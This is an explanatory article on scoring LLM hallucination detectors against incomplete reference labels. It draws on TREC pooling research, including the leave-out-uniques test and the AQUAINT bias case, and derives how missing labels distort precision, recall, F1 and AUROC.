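# Evaluating hallucination detectors when reference judgments are incomplete

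## Hallucination detectors, reference labels and judgment pools

A hallucination detector is a program that checks text written by a large language model (LLM) and flags the parts that are false or not supported by the source the model was meant to follow. Researchers compare detectors on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of model outputs with reference labels that mark the errors. People usually assign these labels, but sometimes other models do. A flag on a labelled error counts as correct, and any other flag counts as a false alarm. The comparison therefore depends entirely on the labels, which can be incomplete because annotators miss some errors.

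*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) gives a good example from its collection of chatbot answers to medical questions. One question, written in the voice of a parent, asked whether a teenager's cramps and greasy stools after fatty food might mean that a treatment wasn't working. The chatbot listed inflammatory bowel disease fifth in its answer and wrote that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can lead to malabsorption and greasy stools. This is true of Crohn's, but ulcerative colitis usually doesn't have these effects because it affects the colon, and fat is absorbed much earlier in the gut.

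The concern about that line came from an LLM judge (a language model prompted to assign labels, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5), not from the annotators who had read the answer first. Cecil and Freedman then showed the line to a medical expert, who also saw nothing wrong at first. After reading the judge's comment, the expert changed the verdict to a major error and acknowledged, "I was initially wrong." If the work had stopped with the first annotators, the reference would have labeled the line correct, and the judge's valid objection would have been scored as a mistake.

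### What a detector takes in and puts out

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how detection benchmarks differ, describes a detector's input as a prompt, the model's output, and any evidence the benchmark provides. The evidence may be a document supplied with the prompt, passages found by a search, or knowledge of the world as of some date. A statement can be supported by the evidence, contradicted by it, or undetermined.

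Many detectors use no external evidence. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors under one protocol and grouped them by how much access each needs to the model that wrote the text. Black-box detectors use only text. SelfCheckGPT, for instance, samples several more answers to the same question and checks whether they contradict the original. Gray-box detectors also use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and white-box detectors use its internal activations. Disagreement between samples is a weaker sign of error than a source that refutes the statement, but it is available when no source is.

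Detectors also differ in their output. Some return one verdict for a whole response, others mark spans of text, and others split the response into claims and check each. This section uses "item" for whichever unit carries the label. In Cecil and Freedman's data, the item is a section (the text between line breaks), and an average response has about eight. Belikova and Rykov point out that conversion between units mostly works in one direction, since flagged spans can be combined into a verdict on the response, but recovering the spans from the verdict takes an extra step. The verdict may be a yes or no, as with the GPT-5 judge, or a number that rises with the risk of hallucination, as with every detector in *OpenHalDet*.

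Benchmarks also differ in what they count as an error. A benchmark may target factual correctness (is this true?) or faithfulness (does the source support this?), and a claim can easily meet one standard but not the other. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) presents a faithfulness benchmark built from news summaries. One article refers to two footballers as Platt and Thomson, but the summary calls them Ben Platt and Josh Thomson. Both first names count as errors because the article doesn't contain them, even if they are the players' real names. A factual benchmark would need someone to look the players up. The LLMs tested in the paper had trouble with such cases, and tended to accept a detail that was absent from the source if it matched what they had learned in training. A summary can also be faithful but false,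 if it repeats a mistake in the article.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Take the labels at face value for a moment. Among the items that a detector flags, those with an error label are true positives (TP) and the others are false positives (FP). Labelled errors that it fails to flag are false negatives (FN). Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of labelled errors that the detector finds;
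- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. Cecil and Freedman scored the GPT-5 judge against the 1,339 sections on which all the first annotators agreed. Only six of those sections carried an error label. The judge flagged five of the six, for a recall of 83%, but it flagged so many others that precision was 2%. F1 comes to 4%, where an ordinary average would have been above 42%. (Once medical experts had ruled on the disputed sections, the same judge's precision was 90%.)

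These three measures require yes-or-no predictions, so a detector that gives scores needs a threshold. The usual way to avoid choosing one is to report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores above a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Suppose two hallucinated items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

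*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for a method that measured variation in wording without grouping the answers by meaning.

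Unlike AUROC, precision depends heavily on how rare errors are. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, two experts read 1,161 real reviews and found 20 hallucinations, or about 1.7%. A yes-or-no detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would have an AUROC of 0.99, but it would also raise about 23 false alarms, so its precision would be below one half. With so few positives, a handful of overlooked hallucinations would be a large share of the true total.

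Two annotators who both say "correct" nearly all the time will often agree by chance, so researchers report kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). *Assessing relevance*, part of a 2008 textbook on information retrieval, gives an example in which two judges agree on 370 of 400 documents, or 92.5%. The agreement expected by chance is 66.5%, so kappa is 0.776.

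### How retrieval researchers build a pool

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, faced incomplete labels long before anyone checked chatbots for hallucinations. Scoring a search engine requires knowing which documents are relevant to a query. In the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, human judges assessed every document against every query. In *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, Soboroff (2010) put the practical limit for such exhaustive judging at ten or twenty thousand documents, and knew of no fully judged retrieval collection built after 1998.

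Larger collections rely on pooling, which Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation workshop that began in 1992, used pooling to build its collections.

1. Each participating system returns a ranked list of documents, called a run, for each topic. A topic is a written statement of what the searcher wants.
2. The organisers take the top k documents from each run. At TREC, k is usually 100.
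3. They merge these lists and remove duplicates. What is left is the pool.
4. Human assessors judge every document in the pool.
5. Every document outside the pool counts as non-relevant.

With k = 3, if one system returns documents A, B and C and another returns B, D and E, the assessors judge five documents. A later system that returns F gets no credit for it, even if F is the best document in the collection.

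The pool is a tiny fraction of the collection it represents. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes a collection from 2005 with 1,033,461 documents. Fifty runs each contributed their top 55 documents per topic, so the pool for a topic held at most 2,750 documents, or roughly a quarter of one percent of the collection, even before the organisers removed duplicates.

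Soboroff calls step 5 the pooling assumption and adds, "Clearly it is not true." The defence is empirical, since judgments have tended to be reasonably complete when the pool is deep enough and the runs are good and differ enough from one another. The aim is a reusable collection, meaning one that gives fair scores to systems that had no part in building it. The pool can also include documents that expert searchers find by hand, which *Assessing relevance* mentions, and Soboroff rates such manual searches as extremely valuable.

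### How far the parallel goes

A hallucination benchmark that detectors helped to build is like a pooled collection, with items in place of documents, erroneous items in place of relevant documents, and flagging in place of retrieval. Cecil and Freedman draw this comparison. They started from 1,741 sections that contained claims and sent 834 to adjudicators, nearly all because the annotators had disagreed with one another or with the GPT-5 judge. The other 907 kept their existing labels. The judge is therefore a contributing detector, because its flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. Any later detector is a novel detector, in the same position as the system that returns document F. If it finds a real error among the 907, its flag counts as a false alarm.

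The parallel breaks in some places, though, and the most important concerns how the gaps arise. Nobody can read a million news stories fifty times over. But a few hundred chatbot responses are perfectly readable, and Cecil and Freedman's annotators did read them. So did the two experts behind *HalluPeer*, who worked through every review without seeing any detector's output. In a benchmark like that, a missing label mostly means that somebody looked straight at the error and went past it. (Unread items exist as well, where annotators only check what a detector or a colleague picked out.)

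Missing judgments are harder to see in hallucination labels than in retrieval collections. A retrieval collection lists the judged documents, so anyone can tell which documents an assessor rejected and which ones no assessor opened. In hallucination data, an overlooked error has the same label as a sentence that three people checked and found to be true. Some retrieval remedies begin by setting aside the unjudged documents, but these labels give no obvious way to identify what to set aside.

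A second difference is that many detectors do not rank their outputs, so there is no top k to pool. The natural substitute is to pool every flag, but then detectors that flag more readily contribute more to the pool, whereas retrieval runs are all pooled to the same depth. TREC faced a similar problem in 2002, in a task where systems saw documents one at a time and had to decide immediately whether to show each to the user. According to Soboroff, the organisers gathered judgments beforehand, using seven different systems and a week of feedback from assessors. They then sampled the final runs for further judging and found relatively few new relevant documents. Ordinary pooling could still work for detectors that produce scores, like those in *OpenHalDet*.

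Items can also be harder to match than documents because their boundaries are less clear. Two search engines that return the same article have found the same thing. But when a summary mentions a "record number of sales" and the source never mentions a record, Peisakhovsky and colleagues note that an annotator could reasonably highlight the whole phrase, "record number", or just "record". Belikova and Rykov scored a single prediction against character-, word-, entity- and sentence-level annotations, each with its usual metric, and the results ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether a flag matches something already in the reference before they can decide whether it is new.

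### Missing labels, biased labels and labels for another question

It is tempting to file everything that goes wrong with reference labels under "noise". That lumps together problems with quite different remedies.

Reference labels can omit real errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues reviewed 500 summaries that an existing dataset listed as consistent with their sources and found errors in 128 of them. They note that scoring against such labels penalizes a model for detecting an unlabeled error, but not for missing it. The coverage of a reference is the share of real errors that its labels record.

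Labels can also be missing unevenly, and overall coverage won't reveal it. Suppose a set of responses contains 100 real errors, and detectors A and B each flag 40 of them. If the labels cover a random half of the errors, each detector keeps credit for about 20, and the two still score about the same. If the labels cover half because reviewers checked A's flags but not B's, A keeps credit for all 40, while B keeps credit only for errors that A also flagged or that annotators happened to find. Coverage is 50% in both cases. In retrieval, Buckley and colleagues use "bias" only for the second case, where the known relevant documents are a non-random sample of all the relevant ones, so the collection may rank some class of methods unfairly. Retrieval researchers have measured the effect by deleting the judgments that only one system contributed and rescoring that system. For hallucinations, *Rethinking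 Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a benchmark with four deliberately corrupted sets of labels, some of which have corruption that depends on the sample. Label noise hindered detection performance.

Finally, labels can be complete and even-handed and still measure something other than what the detector is meant to detect. The footballers' first names are one example. A subtler one comes from Farquhar and colleagues, whose method targets what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Their labels mark every wrong answer, including those a model gives consistently because its training data were wrong. The method isn't meant to catch those but loses points for missing them, however careful the annotators are, so Farquhar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

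In practice, the faults occur together. Cecil and Freedman's guidelines excluded reference checking from the first annotators' task, but their medical adjudicators were told that a nonexistent publication could count as a minor inaccuracy. So when an adjudicator confirms that an invented citation is an error in a section the annotators had passed, the annotators may have just been following their instructions rather than overlooking the error.

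## What retrieval research found about systems left out of the pool

A search system that did not contribute to the pool gets credit only for relevant documents that other contributors to the pool also found. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, call pooling "inherently biased" against such systems. Retrieval researchers have measured this bias since the 1990s, and its size varies widely. On some collections, the average system would have lost less than 1% of its score if left out of the pool, while on another, one system would have lost 45.5%.

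### The leave-out-uniques test

The leave-out-uniques test takes a system that contributed to the pool and calculates what it would have scored if it hadn't contributed. Researchers use this test because they can't try the pool on systems that don't exist yet.

The score is usually mean average precision (MAP). For one topic, go down the ranked list, and at each relevant document note the precision so far. Add up these values and divide by the number of relevant documents known for the topic. That gives the average precision, and MAP is its mean over all topics. The test then has four steps for each run in the pool:

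1. Score the run with the full set of judgments.
2. Find its unique relevant documents, meaning the ones that assessors judged relevant and that no other run put in the pool.
3. Delete those judgments, so that the documents count as non-relevant, as they would have if the run had never taken part.
4. Score the run again and note the percentage it has lost.

Take two systems, one returning documents A, B and C and the other B, D and E, and suppose that B, C and D are relevant. The second system has relevant documents in its first two places, so its average precision is (1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. D is its only unique relevant document. Without D, the known relevant documents are B and C, the system has found one of them, and its average precision is 1/2. It has lost 25%. (The loss would be larger if D still counted among the documents to be found, but a relevant document that nobody pooled drops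 out of that total too.)

The average loss over all the pooled runs estimates how far off a later system's score might be. But research groups often submit several runs that are small variations on one system. If two runs from the same group return a document that no other group found, it isn't unique to either run, so step 3 keeps it, even though it would have been missing from the pool if the group hadn't taken part. Buckley and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, which deletes every relevant document that only one group contributed. Soboroff also recommends this version and advises ignoring very weak runs, since a fall in MAP from 0.002 to 0.001 is a 50% loss but is almost no help in predicting how future systems would score.

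Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, ran the original version of this test on early TREC collections, using a measure similar to MAP. The average run's score fell by 2.2% on TREC-3 and 0.5% on TREC-5, with much larger drops on the topics that had the most known relevant documents. Zobel concluded that the relative performance of systems appeared to be reliable, but that recall was overestimated because many relevant documents had probably never been found.

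Missing judgments can inflate systems' measured recall without changing how the systems rank. Suppose a system returns 40 of the 80 known relevant documents, so its recall appears to be 50%. If another 80 exist and the system returned 10 of them, its real recall is 50 out of 160, or 31%. The ranking stays the same as long as the other systems' figures are inflated to a similar degree. TREC's summary of Zobel's study describes roughly this pattern, with the missing documents spread fairly evenly over systems but very unevenly over topics.

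A loss of 1% or 2% is also no bigger than the change from using different assessors or topics, so researchers treated it as noise and called the collections reusable. TREC-8, built in 1999, had an average loss of only 0.78% even on the stricter test.

### The AQUAINT collection

The 2005 AQUAINT collection, with just over a million news stories, was the one that worried people. Its organisers had expected a good pool because the 50 contributing runs were unusually varied and many involved human interaction. The pool took only the top 55 documents from each run instead of the usual 100, but simulations on older collections had suggested that a depth of 50 did little harm.

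One of the 50 runs was sab05ror1, from Chris Buckley's company, Sabir Research. TREC had used the same topics before, on an older collection of about 528,000 documents, so relevance judgments for them already existed. For each topic, the Sabir system took the 250 terms that occurred most often in the old relevant documents, adjusted their weights until the query worked well on the old collection, and then searched the new one. Most systems started from the wording of the topic instead.

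The run had a MAP of 0.90 on the old collection, which it had trained on, and 0.266 on the new one, slightly above the median. But of the 2,750 documents it put in the pool (55 for each of 50 topics), about 405 were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. Buckley and colleagues note that no run in the history of TREC's main collections had a higher proportion of such documents. Unlike this run, earlier runs with many unique finds had usually been among the best in their year, and a person had usually removed some of their bad results by hand.

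Without its unique documents, sab05ror1 would have scored 0.202 instead of 0.266, a loss of nearly a quarter. The next largest loss was 12%, for a University of Maryland run that had the top score in the pool and relied heavily on human filtering. Every other run lost 8% or less, and the average loss over the collection was only 3.2%, which on its own would probably have caused little concern.

So what had the Sabir run found? Each topic has a short title, and most search systems sensibly favour documents that contain the words in it. Buckley and colleagues measured this with a statistic they call titlestat. For a set of documents and a topic with n title words, it is

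titlestat = (1/n) × Σ [documents in the set containing the word / min(size of the set, documents in the whole collection containing the word)]

where the sum runs over the title words. It is 1 if every document contains every title word and 0 if none contains any. (The minimum is there to avoid penalising very rare words.) Among AQUAINT's known relevant documents, titlestat was 0.719. Among those of the older collection, for the same topics, it was 0.588. AQUAINT had the higher value on 48 of the 50 topics.

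The two collections also differ in other ways, including their assessors and the kinds of document they hold, so the comparison alone may not be convincing. The Sabir run is better evidence. The documents it retrieved had a titlestat of 0.388, against an average of 0.600 for the other runs, and its 405 unique relevant documents had a titlestat of 0.530. So there were relevant documents with fewer title words, and 49 varied systems had not contributed them to the pool.

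Buckley and colleagues attribute this to the size of the collection. Doubling the number of documents roughly doubles the number that contain the title words, and most rankings put these at the top. In the older collection, both these documents and the relevant ones had become rare well before rank 55. In AQUAINT, both were still common at rank 55, where judging stopped, so assessors never saw the relevant documents further down that used different words. A pool depth that is sufficient for half a million documents can therefore be too shallow for a million. Topics with few relevant documents had the same bias, so choosing narrower topics would not have fixed it.

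A biased pool can lower but not raise the score of a system left out of it, so if a new method still beats the pooled systems, the result stands. However, a new method that is better than the pooled systems may fail to outscore them.

### Gaps that every contributor shares

AQUAINT's bias was discovered because the pool happened to include one unusual run. TREC's terabyte collections, built in 2004 and 2005 from 25 million web pages, had no such run. Nearly all the systems searched with title words, and many groups were more interested in speed than in new ways of searching. The organisers had expected pooling to fail at this scale and were puzzled when it seemed to work. The table compares these collections with AQUAINT and TREC-8, using losses from the stricter version of the test.

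| Collection | Documents | Pool depth | Judged documents that were relevant | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 528,000 | 100 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| AQUAINT (2005) | 1,033,000 | 55 | 17.4% | 3.2% | 23% |
| Terabyte 2004 | 25,000,000 | 85 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 45.5% |
| Terabyte 2005 | 25,000,000 | 100 | 23.0% | 3.9% | 17.7% |

Scores were low in 2004, so small differences appear as large percentage losses. The 2005 losses look much like AQUAINT's, though the largest 2005 loss is smaller than AQUAINT's largest. Yet titlestat for the known relevant documents was 0.898, meaning that a typical title word appeared in about nine in ten of them. Even at rank 1,000, the systems were mostly returning documents full of title words.

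The test can miss this because step 3 deletes only documents that a single system found. If ten systems all look for title words, and 300 relevant documents don't contain them, none of the ten retrieves any of the 300, so step 3 has none of them to delete. The ten systems also overlap heavily in what they do find, so each has few unique documents and loses little when those are deleted. The result is equally reassuring whether the systems all miss 300 relevant documents or 30,000. An eleventh system that searches by meaning could then find most of the 300 and get credit for none of them.

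Buckley and colleagues admit that their case against the terabyte collections is circumstantial. A high titlestat isn't proof either. A smaller web collection from TREC-8 had a titlestat of 0.850, but when they searched it for unjudged relevant documents, using a run built like Sabir's, they found fewer than one per topic. The share of judged documents that turn out to be relevant may be a better warning sign, because if assessors are still finding many relevant documents when they reach the end of the pool, many more probably remain outside it. That share was about 5% in the collections that seemed reliable and 17% or more in the suspect ones.

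Hallucination benchmarks could easily have a shared gap of this kind if the contributing detectors are all LLM judges. The models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested tended to accept unsupported details that were familiar from training. If every judge contributing to a pool accepts the same unsupported detail, the error goes unlabeled and does not lower any judge's score in a leave-out-uniques test. A detector that compares the names in a summary with the names in the source would catch the error, but its correct detection would be counted as a false alarm.

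Judging more documents is the only sure way to find out what a pool has missed. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, did this for TREC-8, more than twenty years after it was built. Many researchers suspected that neural systems, which can match a query to a passage with different wording, would find relevant documents that all the 1999 systems had missed. Voorhees and colleagues took three neural runs and two keyword-based ones, and added 52 old runs that had never contributed to the pool so that the new judgments would not favour the five new runs. Assessors then judged every document in the top 50 that had not been judged before.

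The assessors read 3,842 documents and found 158 relevant ones, about 4%. For 18 of the 50 topics, they found none. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) counts missing judgments and missing relevant judgments separately. The distinction matters because a new system can return thousands of unjudged documents and still get a fair score if nearly all of them are irrelevant.

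To test whether the 158 changed the ranking of systems, Voorhees and colleagues ranked all 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the expanded ones. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 − 2 × (pairs of systems that swap order / all pairs) and ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.993 for MAP, which means about 30 of the 8,911 pairs swapped order. The best neural run moved from 52nd place to 51st.

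This is much stronger evidence than a leave-out-uniques test because the systems it uses really were left out of the pool. It isn't conclusive, since the neural models had no training on news stories and two of the three scored below a plain keyword search. A better-adapted model might have found more. Voorhees and colleagues think a new system is unlikely to be seriously underrated, since it would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones on a good number of topics. They limit their conclusion to TREC-8 and collections built like it.

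### Too many relevant documents

The TREC Deep Learning track, which compares neural search systems on web text, moved in 2021 to a corpus with about 16 times as many passages and nearly four times as many documents. The larger corpus had more relevant results per query, and the assessors used up their budget before they had found a reasonable share of them.

Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) report in *Too many Relevants* that the resulting collection is not reusable, and that measures that depend on recall are unreliable even for the systems used to build it. Looking only at the top of the list doesn't help much, because on many topics systems filled the first few places with relevant documents so easily that they got the maximum score and could not be told apart, a problem known as saturation. The usual diagnostic tools also fail because they rely on systems' scores.

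*Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule of thumb the organisers adopted that year, which treats a query's judging as sufficiently complete once its relevance density, the share of its judged passages that are relevant, is below 0.4. Assessors began with the top ten passages from each of 82 runs. They dropped a query if at least half of the first 100 passages were relevant, or if none was. A classifier trained on the judgments so far then picked further passages, usually 25 at a time. A query entered the test set once assessors had judged at least 150 passages, found more than three relevant ones and brought the density below 0.4.

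All 76 queries in the 2022 test set met the condition. In 2021, 17 queries in the passage task did not, and the *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) gives that task's total as 53. By 2022 the organisers had stopped judging whole documents separately and had merged near-duplicate passages. Craswell and colleagues estimate that they would have had 64 finished queries without the merging, and 38 if half the budget had gone to documents.

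The limit of 0.4 isn't really comparable with the 17% at which AQUAINT came under suspicion, because a classifier that searches for relevant passages raises the density. A more serious concern is that Craswell and colleagues derived the limit from simulations that left out some of the existing runs. Like the leave-out-uniques test, these simulations can't show the effect of leaving out a kind of system that was never in the pool. In 2022, 85% of the submitted runs used a pretrained language model, and Craswell and colleagues wonder whether this convergence is healthy.

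The rule also works partly by discarding queries. The track had discarded some from the start, and the *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) gives a cut-off of 0.6. Excluding the queries that have the largest amount of relevant material makes a collection more complete, but the results then apply only to narrower questions, as Buckley and colleagues had warned in 2007. The equivalent for a hallucination benchmark would be to drop the responses with the most errors, which presumably include some that people care about.

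### The NeuCLIR checks

TREC's NeuCLIR track tests systems that take a query in English and search documents in Chinese, Persian or Russian. In *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2025) checked its collections by leaving out one run at a time and then one team at a time. On a collection of 396,209 Chinese academic abstracts, using a measure of the top 20 results, tau was 0.99 with a run left out and 0.97 with a team left out. For recall in the top 1,000, tau fell to 0.92 with a team left out. They attributed the instability to having only four teams, one of which was the organisers, and wrote that they "anticipate no reusability issues". They also believe the larger news collections are reusable, even though one team's runs were pooled less deeply because it submitted them to the wrong tasks.

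That is encouraging, but tau can stay high even when one unusual system left out of the pool is badly misranked. In a ranking of 50 systems, one system that drops 25 places changes the order of only 25 of the 1,225 pairs, and tau is still 0.96. The NeuCLIR systems were also quite alike. Every team used neural models, and the best runs all finished with a large language model that reordered the candidates. Runs that reorder the same candidates bring few new documents into a pool.

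To guard against this, the organisers added keyword-based runs of a kind that participants no longer submit. For the abstracts, they also pooled the relevant documents that annotators had found by hand while writing the topics, and this manual run was very different from all the others. These additions are arguably better grounds for confidence than the tau values, because they bring in documents that the competing systems might all have missed.

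*NeuCLIRBench* (2025), which draws on several years of the track, describes pools that always included at least the top 20 documents from each run. This guarantees that a measure of the top 20 has complete judgments for the pooled runs, but not for a new system.

### Depth, diversity and manual searching

Pools were reliable when they were deep for the size of the collection. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, say that there is no good rule of thumb for how deep a pool should be, because the answer also depends on the number of relevant documents and the variety of the systems. They looked at ClueWeb, a family of very large web collections with pools as shallow as 20, and found that the judgments were suited mainly to measures that give most weight to the top of the list. Measures that depend on knowing all the relevant documents were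 riskier.

Diverse systems improve the pool but make the test results look worse, so the results are harder to interpret. A group with an unusual method contributes many unique documents, so its score drops a lot when the test removes them. Ten groups contributed to TREC's first large Arabic collection in 2001. According to Soboroff, 9 of the 28 runs lost more than 10%, and on 7 of the 25 topics a single group had found more than half of the relevant documents. The organisers attributed these losses mainly to the small number of groups and the variety of their techniques. But the following year there were only nine groups, and just one run lost more than 5%. Nobody established why, although the systems had certainly matured. A large loss is a warning that systems outside the pool may be scored unfairly, but a small loss is reassuring only if the pooled systems were different enough to have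 found different documents.

Manual searches have most consistently found relevant documents that software missed. In the first collection from NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, people searching interactively found 17% of the unique relevant documents. On TREC-8, the run that lost 9.9% was manual, while no automatic run lost more than 3.85%.

Voorhees and colleagues tested whether neural systems could have replaced the manual runs. Manual runs alone had contributed 1,131 of TREC-8's 4,728 relevant documents, and new pools that included three neural runs recovered fewer than 100 of these. But deleting the documents that only manual runs had found barely changed the ranking of the systems, with a tau of 0.98 for MAP. The manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed on top, and the automatic runs' scores changed little because they had mostly not retrieved those documents. A future system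 that did retrieve them would score much lower if they were missing from the judgments.

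## How missing labels change a detector's precision, recall and rank

A leave-out-uniques test measures how missing judgments affect one system in one pool. For hallucination detectors, simple algebra gives the general effect on precision and recall. Assume that every error label is right, so the only fault in the reference is that some real errors have no label. Let H be the set of real errors, L the labelled ones, and D the items that a detector flags, so |D ∩ H| is the number of correct flags. Overall coverage is c = |L| / |H|. Each detector also has its own coverage, c(D) = |D ∩ L| / |D ∩ H|, the share of its correct flags that have a label.

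True precision is |D ∩ H| / |D|, but an evaluator can only count the flags that match a label:

observed precision = |D ∩ L| / |D| = true precision × c(D)

True recall is |D ∩ H| / |H|. Here the missing labels change both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

observed recall = |D ∩ L| / |L| = true recall × c(D) / c

Missing labels can lower precision but never raise it, because c(D) can't exceed 1. Recall can rise or fall, because an unlabelled error also drops out of the total the detector was supposed to find. It rises if the labels cover a larger share of the errors the detector found than of all errors, and falls if they cover a smaller share. If the only labels are a detector's own confirmed flags, its observed recall is 100% however many errors it missed.

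Neither formula works as a correction by itself, because both coverages are unknown. Estimating c(D) requires judging the detector's unlabelled flags, and estimating c also requires judging items that no detector flagged.

### How a better detector can lose

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 items, 200 of which are real errors. Detector A flags 120 items, and reviewers check all 120 and confirm 100 as real errors. Annotators working separately flag 40 items, all correctly, and A also flagged 20 of these. The reference therefore has 100 + 40 − 20 = 120 labelled errors, so c is 120/200 = 0.6.

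Detector B, introduced later, flags 144 items, of which 120 are real errors, so it has the same precision as A (0.833) and better recall (0.6 against 0.5). True F1 is 0.625 for A and 0.698 for B. But only 72 of B's 120 correct flags have a label. The other 48 count as false alarms and make up two thirds of B's 72 apparent false alarms.

For A, c(A) is 1, so its precision is unchanged and its recall rises from 0.5 to 0.833. For B, c(B) is 0.6, so its precision falls from 0.833 to 0.5, while its recall stays at 0.6 because c(B) happens to equal c. Observed F1 is 0.833 for A and 0.545 for B, which ranks A first even though B is the better detector.

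The table scores the same two detectors against four sets of labels. The results suggest that the 80 missing labels did not cause the reversal.

| Labelled errors | c(A) | c(B) | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.698 |
| 120, a random sample | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| 120, from A and the annotators | 1 | 0.6 | 0.833 | 0.545 |
| 180, all but 20 that only B found | 1 | 0.83 | 0.667 | 0.617 |

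B gets the same score from the 120 random labels as from the 120 that A helped to choose, but A's score rises from 0.500 with the random labels to 0.833 with the others. In the last row, the detectors are still ranked in the wrong order even though the reference covers 90% of the real errors, because the missing labels lower only B's score.

So when the aim is to compare detectors, uneven gaps do more harm than large even ones. The formulas show why. Overall coverage divides every detector's recall by the same number, so it cancels out of any comparison. The ratio of two detectors' observed precisions, or of their observed recalls, is the true ratio multiplied by c(A)/c(B), and this factor is 1 when the gaps are even, however large they are. (Someone who wants to know how often a chatbot makes mistakes has the opposite priority, and should worry about c.)

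A novel detector will usually have the lower c(D) in a comparison, and Cecil and Freedman found that both precision and recall fell for runs that had not contributed to their reference. If the novel detector still scores higher, the result is more reliable, as it is for a search system left out of a pool. When reviewers have checked all of A's flags, c(A) is 1 and c(B) is at most 1, so if B scores higher on precision or recall, its true value on that measure is also higher.

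F1, however, can rank detectors in the wrong order even when the missing labels are spread evenly. Suppose detector A flags 60 of the 200 errors with no false alarms, and detector B flags 200 items, 120 of them correctly. Their true F1 scores are 0.46 and 0.60. If the reference labels only a random 50 of the 200 errors, recall stays at 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, but precision falls to a quarter of its true value for both, from 1 to 0.25 for A and from 0.6 to 0.15 for B. F1 now depends mostly on precision, which is lower than recall for both detectors, so A scores higher, with 0.27 to B's 0.24.

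In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) studied which measures a researcher can optimise on corrupted labels without knowing how much corruption there is. Balanced error (the average of the error rates on positive and negative items) and AUROC both qualify, and they present evidence that these are essentially the only ones. Optimising the F-score, of which F1 is the usual version, generally requires knowing the noise rates.

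### AUROC when the gaps are random

Positive-unlabeled learning is the field of machine learning that deals with data in which some positives are labeled and everything else is unknown. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) gives the example of protein function. A laboratory test that shows a protein's activity is generally conclusive, but a test that shows none may simply have failed. In much the same way, a confirmed hallucination can generally be trusted, but a sentence that an annotator passed over may still be hallucinated.

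Researchers in this field often treat the unlabelled items as negatives when they score a classifier, as hallucination benchmarks do. For AUROC, the effect is easy to derive if errors go missing independently of the detector's score. Let a be the share of real errors among the items labelled correct. AUROC compares a random labelled error with a random item labelled correct. With probability 1 − a, the second item really is correct, and the error outscores it with a probability equal to the true AUROC. With probability a, the second item is also an error. Both are then random draws from the same set of errors, so each is equally likely to score higher. Hence

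observed AUROC = (1 − a) × AUROC + a/2

This pulls every detector toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order does not change. Jain and colleagues derive the same formula. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive a more general version in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, a study of uncertainty scores used to detect wrong answers. Their formula also allows for correct answers labelled as errors, and reduces to this one when no correct answers are mislabelled.

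With 200 errors in 1,000 items and a random 120 of them labelled, the unlabelled errors are 80 of the 880 items treated as correct, so a is 0.09. A true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.86, and 0.80 becomes 0.77. Precision falls by 40%, the same as the share of errors without labels. AUROC falls much less because errors are rare, so the unlabelled ones are a small share of the items treated as correct. If half of the 1,000 items were errors and 40% of those had no label, a would be 0.29, and the two AUROCs would become 0.79 and 0.71.

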